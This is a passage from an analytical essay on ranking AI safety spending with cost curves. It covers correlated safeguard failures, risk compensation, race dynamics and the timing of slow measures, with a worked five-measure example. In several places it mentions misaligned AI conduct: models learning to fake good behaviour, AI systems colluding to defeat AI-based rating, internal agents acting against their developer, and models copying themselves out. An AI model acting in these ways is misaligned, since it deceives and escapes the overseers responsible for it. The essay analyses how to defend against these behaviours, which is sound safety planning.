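Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

−ln(*R* ÷ *r*) = −ln(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) − ln(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>) − …

Each safeguard now contributes a fixed amount, −ln(1 − *f*), regardless of order. A safeguard that halves the risk contributes 0.69, so two of them contribute 1.39, the same as one that removes 75 percent. Because the remaining risk is lowest when the total is highest, a donor with a fixed budget should rank independent safeguards by −ln(1 − *f*) per dollar.

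The change of unit can alter the order. In this invented example, all three measures act on the same 10 percent risk.

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed, *f* | *f* per $1 million | −ln(1 − *f*) | −ln(1 − *f*) per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $1 million | 10% | 10% | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Monitoring | $10 million | 50% | 5% | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Restricted access | $20 million | 90% | 4.5% | 2.303 | 0.115 |

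With $21 million to spend, a donor who ranks measures by *f* per dollar buys the filter and then monitoring, can't afford restricted access, and leaves a risk of 4.5 percent. If the donor uses −ln(1 − *f*) instead of *f*, they buy restricted access and the filter and leave 0.9 percent. Recalculating *f* per dollar after each purchase would not have helped, because monitoring would still have come second. The correction makes little difference when *f* is small, because −ln(1 − *f*) is then almost equal to *f*.

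The logarithm can be used to rank measures but not to decide when to stop buying them. Once restricted access has cut the risk to 1 percent, the filter removes only 0.1 percentage points, at $10 million per point, so a donor willing to pay $4 million per point should not buy it. The unit also applies to only one risk at a time, because the effects of safeguards against misuse don't multiply with those of safeguards against misalignment.

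Some recent models of AI risk already treat safety research this way. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e<sup>−1.03</sup>, or about 0.36, so the year counts as 1.03 units. That number is an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also depends on how much protection a month of research provides, and acknowledges that nobody has measured this.

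### Safeguards that fail together

The logarithmic unit stops working if safeguards share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10 percent of the time, so the last nine add no protection.

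To see which case is closer to the truth for AI, Dung and Mai went through seven techniques for aligning AI systems and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Four of the techniques show the pattern:

- **Human ratings:** people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they like.
- **AI ratings:** another AI does some or all of the rating.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
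- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to an idea such as honesty, and alter it.

| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
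| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The seventh condition is that developers won't pay what the technique costs. This is not a problem for either kind of rating or for representation engineering, but Dung and Mai are unsure whether it is a problem for debate.

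AI ratings may fail in all five conditions that threaten human ratings, and in one more, so they would give little extra protection in those five to a developer that already uses human ratings. Representation engineering covers three of the five. Debate and representation engineering together leave only the last row uncovered, provided that developers can combine them and that debate works at all in the most capable systems, which nobody had shown when Dung and Mai wrote.

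They conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose a developer's current technique fails 10 percent of the time. One candidate fails only 5 percent of the time, but always in cases where the current technique fails too, so adding it leaves a 5 percent risk. Another candidate fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the current technique, so adding it leaves a 3 percent risk. The second candidate is the better addition even though it is six times as likely to fail on its own.

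Even a rare shared failure limits how far adding techniques can reduce the risk. If there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats every technique, and otherwise each fails independently 10 percent of the time, then one technique leaves a risk of 10.9 percent, two leave 2.0, three leave 1.1 and four leave 1.01. After the third, spending on more techniques of the same sort achieves almost nothing, so a donor would do better to work on the shared condition.

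Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. An entry of "may fail" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the table can't supply a value of *f*. They also left out monitoring and the testing of finished models, which they expect to be valuable partly because they work so differently from training.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that engineers should not assume that safety measures fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. In a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, twelve AI models wrote code for 224 problems. When five of the models voted, reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Other research found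 that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer that uses one version of its model to monitor another should therefore expect both to miss some of the same things.

For safeguards that already exist, developers can measure the overlap by running them on the same test cases. If a filter and a monitor each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, they should both miss about 10 if they are independent. If they both miss 60, the monitor catches only 40 of the 100 attacks that get past the filter. Its true contribution is −ln(0.6) = 0.51, less than a quarter of the 2.30 it seemed to be worth alone. Scored like this, on what the earlier safeguards miss, the units add up correctly again:

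−ln P(both fail) = −ln P(first fails) − ln P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The drawback is that each score depends on the measures that come before it, as in Meier's house. The test can also overstate how well the safeguards work, since real attackers will look for methods that get past both. And it covers only failures that developers know how to stage, so an estimate for catastrophe still requires judgement about which unfamiliar conditions could defeat all the safeguards at once.

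### When safety becomes cheaper

Safety measures also change how people and companies behave. Drivers with safer cars may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. Similarly, training on human ratings makes a model more reliable, and its developer may then feel comfortable releasing a more capable and more dangerous model.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an online forum post, works through a model with one developer. Outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and the developer then chooses how capable an AI to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e<sup>−C/S</sup>. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. If there is one, the developer gets nothing. It therefore picks the *C* that maximises

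e<sup>−C/S</sup> × (*C* + *k*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment if *S* is less than *k*. More safety work leads the developer to choose a more capable system. In the next table, *k* is 1 and the developer has no use for a capability above 3.

| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen, *C* | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if *C* were fixed at 1 |
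|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 88% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% | 94% |

Going from 2 to 4 units of safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent if the developer changed nothing else. But the developer responds by deploying a system three times as capable, and the chance falls to 47 percent. After that, the developer has no reason to deploy a more capable system, so more safety work raises the chance of survival. Aviation followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and hardly anyone would die in a crash. Once people were flying anyway, safer planes greatly reduced the danger of each flight.

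According to the post, safety work typically backfires when the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe and worry about safety is holding it far below the capability it would otherwise choose. The post adds that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because safety efforts whose effects have been measured usually do improve safety. Companies also take time to respond, and the risk is lower until they do.

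One commenter objected that AI developers were not holding back much in the first place. The commenter argued that a company already going as fast as it can cannot compensate for safety work by speeding up, so the work is a straightforward gain. The post's author largely agreed that this was true at the time, but expected more restraint as systems became more dangerous. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is some evidence of that restraint, so compensation may matter more now than it did then.

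### Competition between developers

A developer with rivals also has to consider what they will do. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment shifts the curve so that every level of performance becomes safer. The companies then trade some of the added safety for performance to beat one another, and in some cases they trade all of it.

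The result again depends on how much room the companies have to speed up. If they are already near the highest performance they can reach, a breakthrough always reduces risk, because they can't trade the added safety for much more performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. If they are more careful, a small improvement may not reduce risk, and only a large one is sure to.

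Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would leave the world at greater risk. In the model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in one particular way. The forum post reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, but its formula also assumes that safety work protects AI systems of every capability. Both models therefore give an analyst reason to check which systems a safeguard protects. A safeguard that makes today's chatbots safer but does little for the far more powerful systems that developers are afraid to release gives them less reason to release those systems than one that protects both.

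A safeguard that saves a developer money can have a similar effect, because the developer can spend the savings on speed as well as on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving every company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing can increase or reduce safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm.

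These are theoretical results, and they don't give the size of the effect for any real safeguard. An analyst can still allow for it. If developers give back a share *b* of the risk that a measure removes, the measure's net effect is

*r* × *f* × (1 − *b*)

If *b* is the same for every measure, it cancels out of the ranking, but it matters when some measures encourage more risk-taking than others. Suppose that, for the same money, a general alignment technique would remove 4 points of risk and better security for model weights would remove 2. Suppose also that the security work doesn't change how fast developers move. The technique still ranks higher as long as developers offset less than half of its benefit by taking more risk. Nobody can tell from present evidence whether they would, so the chart should state the one-half threshold. A developer that cites a safeguard as its reason for releasing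 a more capable model sooner is offsetting some of the safeguard's benefit, though perhaps in exchange for a more useful product.

The forum post also suggests policies that both increase safety and limit capability. In the example above, a limit of 1 on *C* would change nothing until safety work reached 2 units, because the developer would not want to exceed 1 anyway. Beyond 2 units, the limit would hold the developer at 1, and each increase in safety work would reduce the risk, as the last column of the table shows. A safety research programme and a limit on capability can therefore be worth much more together than their separate blocks indicate, so an analyst should rank them both individually and as a package.

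## Slow measures that may have to start first

A cost curve doesn't show when to start each measure, though a reader could easily take the left-to-right order of its blocks as a schedule. The notes to the IPCC's *Figure SPM.7*, a 2022 chart of possible emissions cuts and their costs, include a warning that the order of the cost categories "does not imply any sequence of implementation". A measure that takes decades may have to start before a cheaper one that takes a few years.

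### A cheap measure and a deep one

*Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) uses a small model to show how this happens. The model economy emits 5 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2000 to 2050 unless it acts. It has two measures, called "cheap" and "deep". For cars, the cheap measure might be a more efficient petrol engine and the deep one a switch to electricity.

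| | Cheap | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne | $30 | $60 |
| Most it can avoid per year | 1.5 gigatonnes | 3.5 gigatonnes |
| Fastest growth, each year | 60 megatonnes | 50 megatonnes |
| Time to reach full size | 25 years | 70 years |

Deep can avoid 50 megatonnes in its first year, 100 in its second and so on, however much the government spends. This limit may exist because there are too few skilled workers or factories, because research takes time, or because owners don't want to scrap equipment that still works. A government can train more workers, but that takes time too.

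Suppose the government wants to cut emissions by 75 percent in 2050, which means avoiding 3.75 gigatonnes that year. Cheap can supply at most 1.5, so deep has to supply the other 2.25. At their fastest growth, they need

deep: 2.25 ÷ 0.05 = 45 years

cheap: 1.5 ÷ 0.06 = 25 years

Counting 2050 as the last year, the deep measure must start in 2006 and the cheap measure not until 2026, even though the deep measure costs twice as much per tonne. The cheap measure could start sooner, but this target counts only emissions in 2050, so earlier cuts would cost money without helping to meet it.

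The comparison changes if there is also a target of avoiding 0.75 gigatonnes in 2020. A planner who is also aiming for 2050 starts expanding the deep measure in 2006, and after 15 years that measure alone meets the 2020 target. A planner who looks only at 2020 starts later, relies mainly on the cheap measure, and meets the same target for $28 billion instead of $112 billion. In 2020 the second planner seems far more efficient. But if the deep measure starts only in 2021, it can avoid just 1.5 gigatonnes by 2050. Adding the cheap measure brings the total to 3 gigatonnes, a 60 percent cut, and no amount of spending can raise that to 75 percent.

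But the order depends on the kind of target. Warming depends roughly on total carbon dioxide emissions over time, so Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte also tried a carbon budget, which limits that total. They allowed 175 gigatonnes between 2000 and 2050, compared with 255 if nobody acts. A tonne then counts the same whenever the economy avoids it, and the cheap measure starts first. The deep measure starts in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full size. A tighter budget makes the deep measure start earlier, and at about 130 gigatonnes both start in 2000, but the deep measure never starts before the cheap one.

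The 75 percent target also happens to produce total emissions of 175 gigatonnes, but it costs $630 billion instead of $390 billion because the government can't choose when to make the cuts. With either target, the model shows that a planner should start the deep measure before using up the cheap one, but it doesn't show that expensive measures should generally come first.

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte had no reliable data on speeds and chose their numbers for illustration. A fixed speed limit is also a simplification, since people can usually go somewhat faster by paying more. Hallegatte (2023), in *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition*, gives the example of renovating every building in a country by 2050. The cost per tonne is high, so a government might be tempted to wait until 2040. It would then have ten years to do all the work, which Hallegatte calls completely unrealistic.

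### Reporting speed separately

Many curves do allow for speed, but in a way that hides it. The width of a block is often the amount that a measure could avoid by a particular date:

achievable amount = the smaller of (speed × years) and full potential

| | Cheap | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable after 20 years | 1.2 gigatonnes | 1.0 gigatonnes |
| Achievable after 50 years | 1.5 gigatonnes | 2.5 gigatonnes |
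| Full potential | 1.5 gigatonnes | 3.5 gigatonnes |

On a curve for 2020, the deep measure looks both more expensive and smaller than the cheap one. A reader can't tell whether the deep measure's block is narrow because the measure is small or because it is slow. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte mention a Californian curve on which solar panels could avoid only 0.8 megatonnes a year by 2020. That figure doesn't show how much solar panels could avoid by 2050.

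They propose reporting three numbers for each measure: its cost, its full potential and the speed at which it can grow. A planner can use these to work backwards from a target, as in the example above, but can't do so with only the cost and the achievable amount.

Knowing how quickly a measure can be carried out may also change which policy a government needs. If companies respond only to today's carbon price, starting the "deep" measure in 2006 would take a price of $60, which would also start the "cheap" measure 20 years too soon. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte suggest separate targets for slow sectors, such as efficiency standards for cars, though they warn that very detailed targets invite lobbying.

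### Static and dynamic cost

In the two-measure model, avoiding a tonne costs the same in 2050 as in 2000. Real costs change, partly because of what people buy. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) therefore distinguishes a project's static cost, which covers that project over its life, from its dynamic cost, which also includes its effect on the cost of later projects.

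Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government spends $1 billion on solar panels that will avoid 2 million tonnes of emissions. The static cost is $500 a tonne. But manufacturers learn from the extra production, so each of the next billion tonnes avoided with solar panels costs 50 cents less. That saves $500 million, which lowers the dynamic cost to $250 a tonne. If each of those later tonnes costs a dollar less, the dynamic cost is zero. A small improvement can repay a large subsidy, but only if people go on to use the technology on a huge scale.

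Something like this happened with solar power. In the 2000s Germany promised owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and California subsidized installation. Ignoring any effect on future prices, these were very expensive ways to cut emissions. Gillingham and Stock cite estimates of $130 to $196 a tonne for California's scheme and roughly $570 to $1,490 for the schemes in Germany and Spain. But between 2010 and 2015 the price of panels fell by two-thirds. By 2018 Gillingham and Stock put the cost of replacing American coal power with large solar farms at $28 a tonne.

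Sales began to grow quickly around 2002 and prices fell fastest after about 2007, which suggests that the subsidies helped. Manufacturers were also building bigger factories and doing more research, perhaps partly because of the subsidies, so it is hard to say how much prices would have fallen anyway. Subsidies don't always lower costs. Nuclear power, for example, received government research money for decades and became more expensive.

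In AI safety, the first data centre that can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service might be extremely expensive. If other companies could copy the design, its dynamic cost would be much lower. The analyst would have to judge whether the design will still suit the computers companies are using when they copy it. A technique that works on only one generation of models has little effect on later costs.

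### The 2007 curve and the record so far

Anyone who draws a curve for a distant year has to predict such changes. The 2007 McKinsey curve was for 2030, so most of the period it covers has passed.

Enkvist and colleagues assumed that carbon capture would cost 20 to 30 euros a tonne by 2030 and that 85 percent of coal plants built after 2020 would have it. They therefore expected it to avoid 3.1 gigatonnes of emissions a year in the power sector, compared with 1.4 for all renewables together. Their chart had four labelled blocks for carbon capture and none for solar power.

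According to the Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026), 113 commercial carbon capture projects were operating at the end of July 2026. They could capture 68 megatonnes a year across all industries, about 2 percent of what McKinsey expected from power stations alone. Projects under construction would add 56 megatonnes.

Companies have kept building coal plants in the meantime. The world added 97 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, 78 of them in China (Lempriere 2026, *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025*). If each gigawatt emits about 4 megatonnes of CO2 a year, fitting 85 percent of those plants with carbon capture would have required roughly 300 megatonnes of new annual capture capacity, more than four times the world's existing capacity.

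Solar power, by contrast, has grown quickly. China alone added 212 gigawatts in the first half of 2025, and renewables overtook coal that year as the world's largest source of electricity. The IPCC's 2022 chart shows most of solar power's potential costing less than the alternative it would replace, and carbon capture at power stations costing more than $50 a tonne. Gillingham and Stock's estimates for the United States were $84 a tonne for adding capture to an existing coal plant and $95 for a new coal plant with capture.

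McKinsey reviewed its 2007 research about eight years later in *Peering into energy's crystal ball* (McKinsey Quarterly) and admitted that it had been "too bullish" on carbon capture. It had expected solar power to cost $2.40 a watt by 2030, but prices were already heading for $1.60 by 2020. Electric cars weren't on the curve. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017) describes a similar, consistent bias in the models that other researchers used to forecast solar power.

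Hallegatte says that the first curves in effect advised against solar and wind power. This is a little unfair to McKinsey on wind, which it included at around 20 euros a tonne, but fair on solar. McKinsey did consider how costs change over time. Enkvist and colleagues recommended incentives to make key technologies cheaper, but the technology they named was carbon capture.

The record is an imperfect test of the 2007 chart's cost estimates. The volumes it showed depended on governments everywhere acting soon, and few plant owners will pay for carbon capture unless a law or a carbon price gives them a reason. Solar power got heavy subsidies, and capture might have become cheaper with the same support. Even so, a government that followed the chart would have chosen the wrong technology for its power stations.

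AI safety techniques are younger than solar panels were in 2007, so predictions of their cost and effect deserve even less trust. A donor could pay for the early stages of several slow measures and drop those that don't improve. Hallegatte warns that it is politically difficult for governments to end support for a disappointing technology.

### A filter and a five-year programme

Speed matters in a different way when nobody knows the deadline. Suppose criminals might use an AI model to cause a catastrophe, either through the developer's own product or by stealing the model. A $10 million filter would remove 10 percent of this risk within a year. A $20 million security programme would remove 50 percent after five years. The programme might deliver its benefits in two ways:

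- **Gradually.** Different thieves use different methods, and each year's work stops some of them, removing another 10 percent of the risk.
- **Only on completion.** Thieves look for the weakest point, so a building with nine of its ten doors locked is still easy to rob.

The next table shows how much of the risk each measure has removed by the time a dangerous model exists, if work starts today.

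| Danger arrives after | Filter | Programme, gradual | Programme, on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 years | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 10% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary curve that ignores time would rank the programme first, at $0.4 million per percent of the risk removed, against $1 million for the filter. That ranking is right if the danger arrives after five or ten years. If it arrives after two, the programme ties with the filter if it delivers gradually, and is worthless if it delivers only on completion. An analyst should therefore ask what a slow measure will have achieved halfway through, as well as how long it takes.

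The table shows what each measure achieves but not which to start first. Suppose a donor has $20 million now and will get another $10 million in four years. The donor can buy the programme now and the filter later, or the filter now and the programme later. Assume that the two measures work independently, so that together they remove 55 percent, and that the programme has no effect until it is complete.

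| Danger arrives after | Programme first | Filter first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 10% |
| 5 years | 55% | 10% |
| 10 years | 55% | 55% |

As with cheap and deep, only the quick measure can wait. Starting with the filter gains 10 points if the danger arrives after two years and loses 45 if it arrives after five. It is the better choice only if the donor thinks the two-year date is more than 4.5 times as likely as the five-year date. The chance of a ten-year date doesn't affect the choice, because there would be time for both measures.

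A pause in AI development can also be far more valuable when combined with a slow measure. If a dangerous model would arrive three months before the programme finishes, a three-month pause lets the programme remove its full 50 percent.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Let *P* be the chance that the danger arrives no sooner than the programme is complete. On average the programme removes 50 × *P* percent of the risk for $20 million, so it beats the filter per dollar if

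50*P* ÷ 20 > 10 ÷ 10

which means that *P* must be more than 40 percent. This assumes that an early danger would be as serious as a late one.

Using a single best guess for the date instead can give the wrong answer in either direction, as these four cases show.

| When the danger arrives | Average date | Filter, per $10 million | Programme, per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly after 4 years | 4 years | 10% | 0% |
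| After 2 or 6 years, equally likely | 4 years | 10% | 12.5% |
| Certainly after 6 years | 6 years | 10% | 25% |
| 75% chance of 4 years, 25% chance of 12 | 6 years | 10% | 6.25% |

In the first two cases, the average date is too early for the programme to finish in time, so uncertainty helps by giving it some chance of doing so. In the last two, the average date is late enough, and uncertainty hurts because the programme may finish too late. The filter is ready in every case, so its value doesn't change.

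Analysts can estimate lead times fairly well, because companies know how long their earlier security projects took and how late they finished. The date of the danger is much harder to estimate, so the chart should state the 40 percent threshold. A bad lead-time estimate should show up early. If a gradual five-year programme has removed only one of the five weaknesses it targets after two years, it will probably finish late, and the analyst should lower *P*.

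Starting early also has a drawback that these examples leave out. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, Toby Ord compared planning for distant risks to being nearsighted. People who start too soon may work on the wrong danger, or solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. A five-year security programme could likewise end up protecting computers that the company has already replaced.

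But some work has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people can't speed it up much. Ord also favoured starting early on work that builds general resources, such as training people, because those people can move to whatever problem turns out to matter. For the donor in the example, training security engineers may be a safer slow measure than a programme designed around one type of computer.

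### How much work others will do

The donor in these examples is the only one working on the problem, but if the danger arrives late, many other people will have had time to work on it. The Global Priorities Project proposed a model that would account for this. In an abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI risk, the project argued that direct work on safety is preferable if AI reaches human level soon, and that theory and building up the field become more important if it happens later.

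Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on the comparison. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. The first of two models assumes that doubling the work on a problem always adds the same amount to the chance of solving it, so each extra year of work adds less as the total grows. This gives

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = (*p*<sub>S</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>L</sub>) × (*n*<sub>S</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>L</sub>) × (*r*<sub>L</sub> ÷ *r*<sub>S</sub>)

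Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how useful today's work would be in that case, and *r* is the total work that people will have done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt took the medians of estimates from a few colleagues. They thought an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as useful if arrival was early, and that people would do ten times as much work by a late deadline as by an early one. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one.

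The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If somebody increases the total by 1 percent today, it stays 1 percent higher than it would have been as the field grows. The value of more work on each case then depends on how much people have already done, and the median estimate was that they had done three times as much for a late arrival as for an early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work for an early arrival was about two-thirds as valuable as work for a late one.

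Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the true value lay between their results. The inputs were very uncertain. In the first model, multiplying everyone's lowest estimates gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

The 0.22 figure is also from 2015. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a more recent research note, considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. The first two fall within Cotton-Barratt's 20 years. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the two models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour work for an early deadline. The other inputs have surely changed too, so these figures are only a rough guide.

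The research note recommends different planning dates for different people. Experienced researchers and policy makers who can start immediately should probably plan for the early dates, when few others will be ready to help. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, before new organisations and researchers exist to use the money. So a researcher and a donor may want to start with different measures even if they agree on every probability.

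## A worked ranking of five AI safety measures

This example follows one AI developer through every step, from choosing a baseline to publishing the result. All the costs and effects are invented, though some can be compared with published figures.

The developer wants to lower the chance that its models cause a catastrophe in the next five years. It puts the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 1 percent. It also puts the chance of one through loss of control, in which AI agents act against the company's wishes and nobody stops them, at 1 percent. These are the risks if it takes none of five measures:

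- An output filter checks the model's answers to customers. It costs $20 million over the five years and removes 20 percent of misuse risk.
- A second filter costs $10 million and would remove 15 percent of misuse risk by itself. The first filter already catches most of the same things, so adding the second to it removes only another 0.03 percentage points.
- Monitoring watches the AI agents that work inside the company. It costs $30 million and removes 15 percent of loss-of-control risk, but only if somebody acts on its alerts.
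- A response team investigates alerts and shuts agents down. It costs $10 million and achieves nothing without the monitoring.
- Stronger security makes it harder for thieves to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. It costs $100 million, takes three years, and removes 20 percent of both risks once it is complete.

### The naive curve

Suppose an analyst takes the headline figure for each measure and ignores the qualifications. The effects are small, so the table gives the cost of reducing risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

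| Order | Measure | Cost | Points removed | Cost per 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second filter | $10 million | 0.15 | $0.67 million |
| 2 | Output filter | $20 million | 0.20 | $1 million |
| 3 | Monitoring | $30 million | 0.15 | $2 million |
| 4 | Stronger security | $100 million | 0.40 | $2.5 million |
| 5 | Response team | $10 million | 0 | No limit |

With $60 million, the developer can buy exactly the first three measures. Together they remove 0.23 points of risk, rather than the 0.50 points (a quarter of the total) shown on the chart, because the two filters overlap and nobody answers the monitoring alerts.

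For the same money, the output filter, monitoring and response team would together remove 0.35 points. The best plan leaves out the measure at the top of the chart and includes the one at the bottom.

Recalculating after each purchase, as Meier did for houses, would not find this plan. The second filter is still the cheapest first purchase. Once it is in place, the output filter adds only 0.08 points, at $2.5 million per 0.01 point. That is slightly cheaper than monitoring and the response team together, at $2.67 million, so the developer buys both filters. The remaining $30 million isn't enough to buy both monitoring and the response team.

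The developer therefore has to compare whole plans. Security alone would exceed the budget, which leaves only the 16 possible combinations of the other four measures.

| Budget | Best plan | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Second filter | 0.15 |
| $20 million | Output filter | 0.20 |
| $30 million | Both filters | 0.23 |
| $50 million | Second filter, monitoring, response team | 0.30 |
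| $60 million | Output filter, monitoring, response team | 0.35 |
| $70 million | All four | 0.38 |

The second filter repeatedly enters and leaves the plan, as biomass did at the cement plant. It is most useful as a cheap substitute for the output filter. If its budget fell from $60 million to $50 million, the developer could replace the output filter with the second filter and lose only 0.05 points.

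### Testing the result

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends doing more research on the uncertain estimates that affect a result most. The developer can start with the misuse risk. If it is 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the output filter removes only 0.04 points, at $5 million per 0.01 point. Monitoring with the response team still costs $2.67 million per 0.01 point, so it moves ahead of the filter. The order changes when misuse risk falls below three-eighths of loss-of-control risk.

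The best way to spend $60 million stays the same, however. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Best plan for up to $60 million | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output filter, monitoring, response team | 0.35 |
| Misuse risk is 0.2% | The same | 0.19 |
| The two filters fail independently | The same | 0.35 |
| Monitoring removes 5% of its risk, not 15% | The same | 0.25 |
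| The response team costs $20 million | Second filter, monitoring, response team | 0.30 |
| The output filter costs $30 million | Second filter, monitoring, response team | 0.30 |

Large errors in the estimated effects would not change the plan, but a $10 million error in the costs would, because the plan uses the whole budget. This helps the developer, who can check costs more easily than effects. Other inputs could easily give the opposite result, so an analyst has to repeat the test for each set of inputs.

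Some of the plans that stay best are only slightly better than a cheaper plan. If misuse risk is 0.2 percent, switching to the second filter saves $10 million and removes 0.01 points less risk. If the filters fail independently, using both removes 0.32 points for $30 million, and the developer might reasonably stop there.

### When to start the security work

The naive curve assumes that the security work is finished before the danger arrives.

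| When the danger occurs | Points removed by security | Cost per 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first three years | Possibly none | No limit |
| Evenly over the five years | 0.16 | $6.25 million |
| Only after the third year | 0.40 | $2.5 million |

In the last case, security is the largest block on the chart, and the developer has to start now to finish in time. The other four measures remove at most 0.38 points between them, so any more ambitious target depends on security. (If the developer has already bought the best $60 million plan and security works independently of it, security adds 0.33 points.)

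The five-year period also makes security look worse, because it leaves out everything the work achieves afterwards. Over ten years, with the same risk each year, security would be in place for seven years instead of two and would remove 0.56 points. If it costs little to run, that is about $1.8 million per 0.01 point, which ranks it ahead of monitoring with the response team. A longer period doesn't make monitoring any cheaper per point, because the developer has to pay for it every year. The choice of period can therefore move a slow measure up or down the list.

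The developer may not have to commit the whole $100 million at once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, which might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and new features in AI chips. It is meant to let developers switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

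Splitting the block in the same way would let the developer pay for the slow preparation now and decide on the rest when it knows more about the danger. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A developer about to build one therefore has another reason not to wait.

### Comparing the costs with published figures

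Filters are the easiest of the five measures to check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons such as pathogens and nerve agents. The first version added 23.7 percent to computing costs, and the next version adds about 1 percent. The newer version screens the model's internal activity during every conversation, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a higher figure for Anthropic's biological weapons filters, close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

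If the developer spent $400 million a year running its models for customers, a filter that adds 1 percent to that cost would cost $20 million over five years. The invented developer is much smaller than Anthropic, which spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At that rate, a 1 percent filter would cost Anthropic $48 million a year.

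For the smaller developer, the three published percentages give very different rankings:

| Computing added by the filter | Cost over five years | Cost per 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $5 million |
| 23.7% | $474 million | $23.7 million |

Above about 2.7 percent, the output filter costs more per point than monitoring with the response team. A chart based on the cost of Anthropic's first version would have ranked the filter below security, and that cost was badly out of date about a year later.

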